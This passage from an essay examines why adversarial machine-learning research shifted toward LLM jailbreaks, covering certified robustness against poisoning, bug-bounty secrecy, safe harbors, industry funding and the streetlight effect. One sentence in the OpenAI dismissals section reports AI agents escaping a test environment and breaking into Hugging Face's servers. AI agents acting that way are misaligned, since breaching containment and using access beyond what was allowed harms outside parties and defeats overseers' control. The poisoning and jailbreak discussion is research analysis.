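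Researchers have worked on such certificates since well before the jailbreak boom. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) covered attackers who change the labels of training examples. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, cover a much wider range. Their method trains on random samples of the data, with noise added to the examples, to their labels and to the input that the finished model has to classify. The guarantee holds against an attacker with four separate limits:

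- how many training examples they change
- how far they alter each example's content
- how far they alter its label
- how far they alter the input at test time

Together, these limits cover backdoors as well as ordinary poisoning. Earlier work needed a new proof for each kind of noise and attacker. Rose and Oprea derive a bound for each component and combine the bounds, which lets them certify some combinations for the first time.

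Their guarantee applies to classifiers, and to attackers who alter existing examples without adding or removing any. It is far from protecting a large language model against the attack in the 250-document study. Splitting the data would guarantee protection against 250 poisoned documents only if the winning answer led by more than 500 votes. That would take more than 500 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the text and much weaker than a model trained on all of it. Still, the study found that attackers need a roughly fixed number of documents, which makes a guarantee stated as a number more relevant than it looked when researchers measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data.

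### Whether leaving was reasonable

The timing supports the view that theory had slowed down on its own. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) already described progress on defenses as slow compared with attacks, and said that most proposed defenses were quickly shown to have been evaluated incorrectly. Jailbreak bounties came years later, so they can't explain the slow progress it described. Theorists also had reason to doubt the value of solving the problem because, as Gilmer and colleagues had argued, few real attackers faced the limit on pixel changes, so even a complete solution would have averted little harm in systems then in use.

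LipNeXt is the best evidence that the problem was still worth working on. Its optimization method is well established in mathematics, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson say that, as far as they know, nobody had used it for certification before. A larger group of researchers might have done so before 2026. More money might also have helped, since the largest model was trained on two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, which many university groups would struggle to get.

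The CIFAR-10 leaderboard is consistent with either explanation. Its entries stop in 2024, perhaps because researchers had moved to language models, or because the existing methods had little room left for improvement. GARD, the US program that funded robustness theory, ended at about the same time, which could have contributed to the halt.

Some theorists stayed in the field. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extended guarantees to systems that label every part of an image, and *LiST* combines certificates with better estimates of a model's own confidence. Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote LipNeXt, is also chief executive of Gray Swan, which runs the public jailbreak contests. His case shows that a person can profit from attacks on language models and still prove theorems about images, although most researchers have less help and have to choose.

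Rando and colleagues argue that a field unable to solve the bounded problem has little hope of solving the unbounded one. This argument is most persuasive for proofs. If nobody can build an image classifier that withstands tiny changes, nobody should expect to prove that a chatbot withstands every possible prompt.

The argument also counts against some of the researchers who left. If the bounded problem is a step toward the larger one, a theorist who moved to jailbreaks in search of principled defenses took on a harder problem. Moving to practical safeguards was easier to justify, at least by the harm it could avert. Within the theory, extra researchers would probably have added most to scientific understanding by working on certification, because its methods were still improving while adversarial training on CIFAR-10 was approaching a predicted ceiling.

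## Whether researchers kept their independence

Researchers can lose their independence when an employer steers what they study or stops them from publishing, when a developer restricts who may test its models, or when a funder pays for some questions and ignores others. The documented conflicts are mostly about publishing and disclosure. They give much less reason to think that companies pushed researchers from studying one kind of attack to studying another.

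### Permission to publish

The fullest first-hand account is Nicholas Carlini's *Career Update* (March 2025). It announced Carlini's move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic and gave difficulty publishing as the reason. Carlini had joined Google Brain, an earlier research group, in 2018 because it was an open place to work. Google later merged Brain into DeepMind, and over several years getting papers approved became much harder.

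Carlini believes that research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and that scientists should write papers for other scientists, without promotional language or legalistic hedging. In Carlini's view, DeepMind's leaders shared neither belief. Outsiders would hardly have noticed, because Carlini's papers kept appearing, but Carlini says that this took a willingness to "force my way through" whatever the rules were. If so, published papers don't show the full extent of the problem, because a junior researcher with a similar result and less standing might have given up.

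Carlini's account is one side of a dispute, and he chose to keep the specific complaints inside Google, so readers can't tell which papers DeepMind held up or why. Some review is reasonable, since a security paper can expose private data or give attackers a working method before anyone has fixed the flaw.

Other evidence suggests that Google's review went further than that. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) cites leaked internal documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and required them to consult policy and public relations staff before publishing on certain topics. A rule like this can affect what people study without forbidding anything, because a paper on one of those topics takes longer to publish and may come out weaker. But the paper gives research on the effects of AI as its example and doesn't mention attacks on models.

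### Choosing an employer

Carlini considered Anthropic, a new security nonprofit that several funders were interested in supporting, and, briefly, a university post. Carlini chose Anthropic for three reasons. The most important was that someone at a company that trains large models can influence their design before release. Carlini also claimed to be better at technical work than at advising other people's projects, and could leave a company after two months without wasting donors' money or students' time.

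Carlini was already studying the security of large models when he chose an employer that had them. A company that hires people who already do the research it wants gets that research without persuading anyone to change topics.

Carlini's freedom at Anthropic may also be unusual. Before accepting, Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people there, from the founders to junior researchers, and was satisfied that they wanted to publish safety work. Carlini admits receiving "some special treatment" and doesn't know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. As Carlini describes it, Anthropic publishes safety research because every company needs to be safe, but doesn't publish how it trains its best models or designs its products. This policy leaves researchers free to publish most work on attacks, but it could restrict a study of poisoning that depended on details of the company's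 training data.

One position paper offers a small test of whether researchers kept their independence. In February 2025, Rando, Zhang and colleagues first warned, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress". Three of the four authors were then at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, and the fourth, Carlini, was at Google DeepMind. By the 2026 version, Rando and Carlini were both at Anthropic, and the paper had a harsher title, which denied that research on language models was making progress at all.

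Two researchers kept criticizing their field after joining a developer, and did so more bluntly than before. Some of the criticism applies to developers, including Anthropic, because the paper objects to closed models that companies change without notice. But most of it is about how researchers define and measure attacks, and a company loses little when its staff say that academic papers are weak. Trying to publish something that hurt sales would be a harder test of their independence. The poisoning study with 250 documents is closer to that, since Anthropic helped show a weakness in the kind of product it sells.

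### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details.

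The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in after a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

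Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Without the messages or the findings of the investigation, outsiders can't say which happened here.

The case is better evidence about whether researchers could speak freely than about how they chose their topics. The researchers say that OpenAI was paying them to talk to an outside evaluator and to work on monitoring, and that the conflict arose over how they did that work. They fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If they are right, some staff may also avoid projects that involve outsiders, which would affect their choice of topics. That effect would have come far too late to explain why people began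 studying jailbreaks in 2023.

### Rules for testing someone else's model

A university researcher doesn't have to please an employer in the industry but may still need an account with one of its companies. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research outsiders were doing, including jailbreaks. A company could close a researcher's account without explanation or, in principle, sue. Losing an account can be serious because the researcher may need it for other work.

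Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, but they withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who helped show that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning. Replacing accounts soon cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

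Two of the restrictions they found were aimed at copyright. Midjourney added terms in which it threatened to pursue people who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, which Longpre and colleagues saw as a deterrent to research like Southen's. Meta's license for its Llama 2 model ended a user's access if the model's outputs were used in intellectual property litigation. These are some of the clearest signs of companies discouraging a topic, in this case one where a finding could be expensive for them.

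Companies have a fair reply, which is that a researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon sends the same messages as someone who wants the weapon. A blanket exemption for anyone who claims to be a researcher would be easy to abuse. Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments to deal with this:

- **A legal safe harbor.** The company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules on reporting flaws. If there is a dispute, the company isn't the only judge of good faith.
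- **A technical safe harbor.** The company tries not to suspend such researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer an open appeals process for those it suspends.

A person who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules would lose both protections. The promises also couldn't protect anyone from criminal charges, which are up to governments.

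The proposal had some effect before it was published. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor, which had covered ordinary security research, to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, they still concluded that none of the seven developers they examined offered comprehensive protection. Three of them took the idea to US policymakers that June. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had not done the same for AI safety researchers.

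Progress since then has been uneven. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research on ordinary software flaws. The promise excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The company welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, but does not give the people who send them the written protection it gives those who report software flaws. Anthropic also keeps the final say on what counts as good faith, which Longpre and colleagues had objected to. The rules of its public bug bounty were much the same in May 2026.

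In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, released a standard AI safe harbor that any company can choose to adopt. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) reports that participating companies agree not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if somebody else does. CyberScoop also found that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over their own programs. OpenAI, for example, picks members of its network of outside testers for each project, and some may work as little as five to ten hours a year. The field for the safe harbor on Anthropic's HackerOne page was empty in May 2026, but that may only mean nobody had filled it in.

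None of this stopped people from publishing jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues themselves list more than a dozen papers on attacks against released models, most of them from 2023, and say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. If the terms of service had been the main influence on the field, we would expect fewer jailbreak papers and more work on poisoning small models, which researchers can do without anyone's permission.

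The terms may have influenced which jailbreaks people studied. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers have an incentive to pick less important risks, for instance by testing fairly harmless text prompts instead of attacks involving images or tools, which would be more dangerous but also more likely to upset a company. They add that much of the work used Meta's Llama models, which researchers can download and attack without risking an account. This could help explain why so many papers make minor changes to text attacks on the same few models. Their evidence is informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people who were deterred from doing such research. Text attacks on a downloaded model are also the cheapest to run, so researchers might have chosen them anyway.

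### Jailbreaks that nobody may describe

Researchers who get official access often have to accept secrecy. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) states that all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (nondisclosure agreement). OpenAI used the same wording for its GPT-5.5 program in April 2026. A permanent program has since replaced that one, and OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) states that people accepted into it also have to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Because OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks, anyone the company pays for a jailbreak has probably signed such an agreement.

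There is an obvious case for keeping secret a prompt that gets a model to help with biological weapons. Security researchers also accept temporary secrecy as normal. Under rules drafted by Longpre and colleagues, researchers would keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so that the company can fix it. Anthropic's disclosure policy is similar in principle. The company supports researchers' right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing, although researchers have to wait for its written notice.

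OpenAI's wording is broader because "findings" seems to include failed attempts. Someone who spent a month on GPT-5 without success might therefore be unable to publish what they learned about why its defenses held. Neither the GPT-5 announcement nor the 2026 one gives an end date for the duty, though the agreements themselves may. Outsiders know the prize exists but learn little about how safe the model is.

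In return, participants may get to test things other people can't, such as the unreleased safeguards in Anthropic's bounties, and can find a flaw before it affects any users. An academic who refuses all such terms keeps the right to publish but can test only what is already publicly available. The private report may well do more to prevent harm, but it adds almost nothing to scientific understanding if nobody else can read it.

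These nondisclosure agreements also make it harder to blame bounties for the number of jailbreak papers, because researchers can't easily publish a method they found under one. Bounties could still encourage papers indirectly, if people publish jailbreaks elsewhere to earn an invitation.

### Grants and the comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla write mainly about funding, and they compare technology companies with cigarette makers. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, the tobacco industry promised to support independent research. By 1986 its research council had spent more than $130 million and funded work that led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the science was good, but most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people in charge, often lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged that smoking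 was dangerous. They preferred projects on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

The history is relevant because the industry could distort a field just by choosing which questions to fund, without falsifying a result or suppressing a paper. Scientists who needed grants were likely to propose work that the council would support.

To see how many academics might face similar pressure, Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and checked whether any of 14 technology companies had ever given them a grant or award. Many professors didn't publish enough information to tell, so the last column below gives a range. The lower figure assumes that none of these professors had such funding, and the upper figure that all of them did.

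| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases | Possible share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| With a paper on AI ethics or fairness | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

If past jobs, internships and graduate school support also count, 84% of all professors with known histories had a financial tie to these companies, as did 32 of the 33 who had written about ethics.

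Ties were common, at least at these elite universities. But professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have had company grants than AI professors in general, so the figures aren't evidence that companies were singling out potential critics. The study also didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors chose to work on, so we can't tell from it whether the money changed anything. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't show that companies intended to influence academics, but they argue that influence can happen without intent, as researchers adapt their proposals to what a sponsor is likely to support.

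They call the tobacco analogy imperfect, partly because technology companies have done a lot of good and the harms of AI are harder to trace than a death from smoking. A bigger difference for adversarial machine learning is that AI developers pay people to find ways their models can be dangerous, whereas cigarette makers paid scientists to ignore their product's dangers. A closer parallel would be a developer that paid generously for research on weapons and nothing for research on harms it was already causing. The copyright terms at Midjourney and Meta slightly resemble this, but they were restrictions on users, not grants.

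Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, explains how a small grant can have a large effect. If a company pays part of a doctoral student's costs and the university pays the rest, the company may influence the subject of the whole thesis. Universities also tend to count grant income when they judge their staff, so a professor who avoids industry money can fall behind colleagues who take it. Kirkham doesn't measure how often these incentives change what researchers study.

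### Depending on industry without being paid by it

Researchers can depend on companies without taking their money. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing. Of these, 44% had at least one author from a company, compared with 24% for 2019 to 2021. Of the 50 papers by academics alone, 43 built on an already trained model, and companies produce nearly all such models. The paper also cites an estimate that industry's share of large AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

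These figures show research moving toward industry, but they are counts of papers and models, not of people who left universities. Abdalla and Abdalla sampled only academics who were still professors, so their data doesn't cover those departures either.

Aitken and colleagues found that the models, datasets and earlier results that papers relied on came from industry at least three times as often as they expected. They based this expectation on a large archive of language research, where 13.3% of papers in 2022 had industry authors. Their own sample came from EMNLP, a more selective conference, and 44% of the papers in it had industry authors, so a comparison with leading conferences would probably show a much smaller gap. Aitken and colleagues say their work is "not proof of industry capture". They think it is very hard to distinguish capture from mutually beneficial collaboration without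 evidence of intent or of what researchers would otherwise have done.

There is evidence that industry funding benefits academics. Aitken and colleagues say that it let academics explore newer and more interesting topics, and they cite a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, which found that academics with industry funding published more. Companies may prefer to fund people who are already productive, though, so the funding didn't necessarily cause the higher output. Kirkham, who is otherwise critical, accepts that industry makes possible some research that nobody else could support. The large poisoning experiments are a good example.

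### Free to publish on the employer's problem

The EMNLP sample, which is small and not specific to adversarial machine learning, allows a rough comparison of openness and topic choice between academic papers and papers with an industry author. Academics released code for 94% of their papers, compared with 75% for the industry group. The two groups were almost equally likely to claim a new best score on a benchmark (36 claims from academics and 33 from the industry group). Academics wrote more papers that analyzed existing models (11 against 5), which takes less computing power.

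Openness is also a poor guide to whether someone chose a topic freely. Suppose a developer hires ten people who already study jailbreaks, lets them publish everything and never tells them what to work on. All ten are independent in the ordinary sense, but they now have more computing power, early access to new models, and colleagues who need to know by next month whether a safeguard works. Most would probably keep studying jailbreaks, and students would read their papers and take up the same topic. The employer would have influenced the field's priorities without interfering with anyone's work.

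If the developer banned its staff from publishing, their jailbreak work would disappear from the literature, and the field would look less focused on jailbreaks than it is. Some restrictions on researchers' independence could therefore hide a concentration on jailbreaks instead of causing one.

A safe harbor makes it less risky to attack deployed models and publish the results. That is worth having, because the public learns about flaws that a company might prefer to keep quiet. But it doesn't help researchers who want to study poisoned training data or prove a theorem, and if too many people already work on jailbreaks, it could attract more. Kirkham's suggestion addresses topic choice more directly. Universities would take a large share of each industry grant and spend it on research that companies are unlikely to fund.

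## Whether money or ease of research moved the field

Much of the shift toward jailbreaks would probably have happened without sponsors. In late 2022, ChatGPT gave researchers a famous new target that anyone with an account could attack, while poisoning the pretraining of a comparable model required training one. Evidence from other sciences suggests that a cheap tool or an early success can redirect researchers by itself, and that persuading established scientists to change topics takes a lot of money. Money could more easily have influenced students, who were still choosing a topic when the prizes and job offers appeared.

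### The rivals to money

At least four other things could have drawn researchers to jailbreaks:

- After ChatGPT's release, a flaw in a language model was a flaw in a product that millions of people used.
- Developers sold access through an API, an interface that lets a program send text to a company's model and get a reply for a small fee.
- Other language models could score the replies, so a researcher could test thousands of prompts overnight without reading the results.
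- Reviewers may like papers that break something more than papers that protect something.

Most of these factors would have helped other topics too. ChatGPT made every attack on language models more interesting, including poisoning. Reviewers who like attacks should like poisoning as much as jailbreaks. Automatic scoring is older than jailbreaks and also works for poisoning, since researchers can show a backdoored image classifier the trigger and count the wrong labels. Only the API clearly favors jailbreaks, because outsiders can use it to send prompts but not to access the pretraining data. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which Souly and colleagues used for some of their poisoning experiments, but that covers only the last stage of training. If ease explains why jailbreaks outgrew poisoning, easy access through the API was probably the main reason.

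Choosing a topic because it is easy to study is an example of the lamppost effect, named after a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the dark and looks for them under a lamppost because the light is there. A funder's influence is different because it depends on somebody wanting particular results and paying for them. If all the bounties and grants for jailbreaks disappeared, that influence would disappear too, but the lamppost effect would remain because jailbreaks would still be easy to study.

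The two causes call for different remedies. A foundation that thinks money distorted the field can fund other topics. If researchers instead chose topics because they were easy to study, the foundation may do more good by making other topics easier to study, for instance by publishing poisoned models that anyone can use. The two causes overlap because developers decide who can use their models and at what price. A company that gives researchers free API access to look for jailbreaks is both subsidizing the work and making it easier.

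### A taste for attacks

The best evidence on reviewers' taste is a count Zhang published in May 2026 to support the argument that the field should reward defense. Zhang took 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, reviews that organize what researchers know about a fairly mature area, and classified the works they cite by main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defenses. The third row below is the total minus the first two rows.

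| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers | Defense papers | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |
| All | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |

All four leading security conferences had more attack papers than defense papers, with ratios from 1.95 to 3.50. The big machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) each had slightly more defense papers. Computer vision conferences had the highest ratios of attacks to defenses, up to 17 to 1, though a ratio that extreme probably comes from a very small number of defense papers.

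The two kinds of paper kept pace with each other until about 2015. Attack papers then pulled ahead, and the gap was largest in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The gap appears to narrow after 2022, but Zhang warns against reading this as a real change. Reviews take a long time to write and publish, so they cite few recent papers of either kind. The study therefore can't show what happened to the balance during the jailbreak boom.

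Zhang attributes the gap to the asymmetries described earlier, namely that attack papers face a lower bar for novelty, easier tests and lower costs. Testing is easier, for example, for gradient inversion attacks, which reconstruct private training data from the updates that computers exchange while training a model together. These attacks are often strongest when each update comes from a single training example, but a defense must also work under realistic conditions. Attacks can also cost less. A laboratory with fairly accessible equipment can copy a neural network by measuring physical signals from the hardware that runs it, while preventing this may require new hardware.

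Prestige and secrecy may add to the gap between published attacks and published defenses. A good attack still counts as a discovery after the flaw is fixed, while a broken defense looks like a failure. Companies also have little reason to publish their defenses, so some may be missing from the literature.

Zhang considers two objections. The first is that a field has to learn how systems fail before it can protect them, so a surplus of attacks may be healthy. Zhang accepts this for some young areas but replies that the gap widened as the field matured. That reply is reasonable for adversarial examples but weaker for jailbreaks, which were still new at the point where the reliable data ends. The second objection is that plenty of defenses exist and the problem is getting companies to use them. Zhang partly agrees, but says that defenses hidden inside companies don't give researchers shared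 knowledge to build on.

The totals depend heavily on which reviews are in the sample. One review, on attackers who can't see inside a model, cites 172 attacks and 5 defenses. Another, on certified robustness, cites 19 attacks and 162 defenses. Before duplicates are removed, the full sample has 1.40 attacks per defense. That ratio falls to 1.10 without the first review and rises to 1.92 without the second.

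Zhang also examined 21 broader surveys and could calculate a ratio for 15 of them. The average was 2.15, but averaging ratios gives a lot of weight to lopsided surveys, and adding up the papers in the same 15 gives 1.68. Three of these surveys are about jailbreaks, and their ratios are 0.81, 1.77 and 5.13, so the result can depend more on who wrote the survey than on the topic. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect how reviewers portray the field and don't directly measure what it produced.

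Even so, jailbreak bounties can't explain the lead that attacks had built up by 2021, because the bounties didn't exist yet. Academic norms are a plausible explanation. In 2019 DARPA announced a robustness program that paid for defenses, but the lead still peaked in 2021. One program may be too small to affect a whole field, though.

Those norms don't explain why researchers chose jailbreaks over poisoning, since both are attacks, and none of Zhang's reviews is devoted to poisoning or backdoors. They also don't explain the amount of red-teaming research very well. Red-teaming was one of the largest safety topics in Silva and Oduro's search, even though most of the papers they searched came from the four machine learning conferences where Zhang found no preference for attacks.

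### How a crowd forms without a sponsor

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to show how sensible people can crowd into a mediocre topic even when nobody pays them to favor it. Suppose five researchers choose among five topics, in two rounds. Each topic has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. After the first round, everyone learns what the chosen topics were worth. Any number of researchers can share a topic without reducing its value to each of them.

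If the researchers know nothing at the start, it makes sense for them to spread out across all five topics and then move to the best one. Each researcher earns 14.6 on average, and the group finds a topic worth 15 about two-thirds of the time.

Now suppose they learn in advance that one topic is worth 6. An unknown topic is worth only 3.6 on average, so a researcher who tries one gives up an average of 2.4 in the first round. In return, they have a 20% chance of getting 15 instead of 6 in the second round, which is worth 1.8. That is less than the 2.4 they give up, so all five choose the known topic twice and get 12 each. They never find the topic worth 15, and they end up worse off than if they had known nothing. Each researcher makes the best choice for themselves but ignores what their exploration would teach the other four.

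Jailbreaks could have been like the topic worth 6. By 2023, a researcher could be fairly confident that a jailbreak project would produce a result, while a project on poisoning during pretraining might have cost a lot in computing and produced nothing to report.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 180 people over 720 rounds of an online game. Players in groups of five looked for gems behind five mountains. Diamonds were worth the most, then rubies, then topazes. When the game revealed a ruby at the start, groups explored far fewer of the other mountains. In rounds that contained a diamond, their chance of finding one fell by 56%, and their earnings fell by about 5%. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect.

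The effect weakened when players had to compete. If only three people could profit from the same mountain, revealing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, and the fall in discoveries was smaller and less certain. If only one could profit, the effect disappeared. Academic research seems closer to the version without competition, because a researcher who arrives late to a topic such as jailbreaks can still do well. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-up papers get about 79% as many citations as the papers that were first.

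They found a similar pattern in research on 3,864 diseases. For diseases where scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than for those where early work had found only weak leads. The delay averaged 2.8 years. In Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, researchers focused on a gene that had been moderately linked to the disease in 1982, and they didn't identify the real cause until 1999. In Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, the early leads were weak, so scientists searched more widely and found the gene in 1991.

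Diseases with a promising early lead might differ from the others in ways that also affect later discoveries. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore used the fact that genes that mice also have are cheaper to study. Scientists tend to study these genes first, and whether they turn out to be promising for a given disease is partly luck. This analysis confirmed the result.

The game gives clearer evidence than the genetics data that people can crowd onto one option without a funder encouraging them. In genetics, funders may have followed the early leads too, so the disease data can't separate the lamppost effect from the effect of money. The theory also doesn't show that jailbreaks were a mediocre choice. In the same game, revealing a diamond raised earnings a great deal, because everyone could go straight to the best option. Judging whether jailbreaks were the best topic or a mediocre one requires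 knowing how valuable the neglected topics were. The finding that 250 documents can poison models of every size tested suggests that at least one neglected topic, data poisoning, was worth exploring.

### A cheap tool and an expensive one

The closest parallel to cheap access through an API is Microsoft's Kinect, an Xbox add-on launched in November 2010 that tracks players' movements. Hackers soon released software that let other devices use it, and researchers who had needed complicated programs to capture 3D motion could now get the data from a consumer product. *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) used a large database of computer science and electrical engineering publications to study the effect on research.

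Newcomers moved toward motion sensing. Of the authors who first appeared in the database in 2010, 0.99% had a paper on the topic that year. The share rose to 1.31% in 2011 and 2.50% in 2014. People already working on motion sensing stayed. They published about 9% more than comparable researchers and covered a slightly wider range of topics.

Unlike the counts of jailbreak papers, this measures what newcomers chose. It also shows that the response to a sudden change can take years, as the share was still rising four years after the launch. A jump in jailbreak papers in 2025 could therefore be a late response to ChatGPT, even if it followed a new bounty by a few months.

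But Kinect was a popular product as well as a cheap research tool. Furman and Teodoridis can't tell how many newcomers came for the easy data and how many came because motion sensing had become exciting. The same problem arises with ChatGPT and its API. The figures also don't show what these newcomers would otherwise have studied.

Expensive equipment can also change a field by limiting who takes part. In 2012 a neural network trained on graphics chips won the ImageNet contest, and AI research soon needed much more computing power. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They used conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without this rise in computing needs.

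| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5 fewer |

Ahmed and Wahed link the growing gap between companies and lower-ranked universities partly to unequal access to computing power. Their study is about who publishes, and it ends before jailbreaks existed. Still, it suggests that researchers at less wealthy universities would avoid poisoning experiments that require pretraining and choose work they could do with a downloaded model or a small API budget, such as jailbreaks. They would then be choosing jailbreaks for lack of money, even if no sponsor favored the topic. Ahmed and Wahed think governments may have to provide shared computing for research, which would make poisoning experiments more affordable without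 rewarding any particular topic.

### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The best estimate of how well money can redirect scientists comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes invites applications on subjects it wants more people to study. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the agency to estimate how scientists respond to these invitations, and found that getting one to work on even marginally different topics takes a substantial amount of money. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, described as a small difference in practice, required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract omits these figures, so they are best treated as a rough guide.

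Whether scientists applied depended much more on how similar the subject was to their earlier work than on the money on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did.

A $25,000 jailbreak prize is small next to $1 million a year, but the comparison probably exaggerates how hard it was to get researchers in adversarial machine learning to change topics. A biologist who changes topics may need new animals, equipment and staff. Someone who attacks image classifiers is already used to thinking about attackers and can try similar methods on a chatbot within weeks. Myers's method also depends on comparing an offer with a scientist's earlier work, which a first-year student doesn't have. His findings are therefore good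 evidence that small prizes didn't draw senior specialists away from poisoning research, but weak evidence about the students who might have replaced them.

Myers's other main result is that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. A foundation that offered grants for realistic poisoning research would probably attract people who already worked on related problems, but it might get good research for its money.

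Scientists sometimes change direction quickly. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers in every field turned to COVID-19 when it appeared, many of them moving far from their usual subjects. Work tends to have less impact the further its authors have moved from what they did before. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that this "pivot penalty" holds across fields, career stages and kinds of funding. The pandemic shows that a dramatic event can lead researchers to switch despite this penalty, and ChatGPT may have done the same on a smaller scale. But governments also spent heavily on pandemic research, so money may explain part of the shift.

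Industry may affect a field more by choosing which projects to fund than by changing researchers' minds. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of research projects that the food industry sponsored. About 40% of the projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of problems such as obesity and diabetes, while 10% looked at highly processed food. Fabbri and colleagues suggested that such sponsorship could draw attention away from the industry's products.

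Their study covered sponsored projects at a single point in time, so it can't show what the same scientists would have studied without the money. Food companies may have chosen researchers who were already interested in exercise. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that other research is divided on whether industry skews academic agendas. Much of that research relies on interviews and surveys, and researchers may not notice what influences their own choices.

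As with tobacco, the comparison is imperfect, because AI developers pay people to find weaknesses in their own products. But research on exercise puts the responsibility on consumers, and research on jailbreaks puts some of it on malicious users. An AI developer could prefer jailbreak research to research on harm its product does to people who use it normally. That preference could cause jailbreak research to crowd out work on bad advice or dependence on chatbots, but not work on poisoning, where there is also an attacker to blame.

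### Where the explanations disagree

Money and ease make different predictions about when jailbreak research grew, who did it and what happened to other topics.

| Question | If money was the main cause | If ease was the main cause | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did jailbreak research take off? | After sponsors began rewarding it | After ChatGPT and cheap access, with or without rewards | Favors ease for the start of the boom |
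| What did researchers without funding do? | They chose jailbreaks less often than funded researchers | They chose jailbreaks at least as often | Not tested by the studies above |
| What happened to topics that were funded but hard? | They grew | They lagged despite the money | Mixed |
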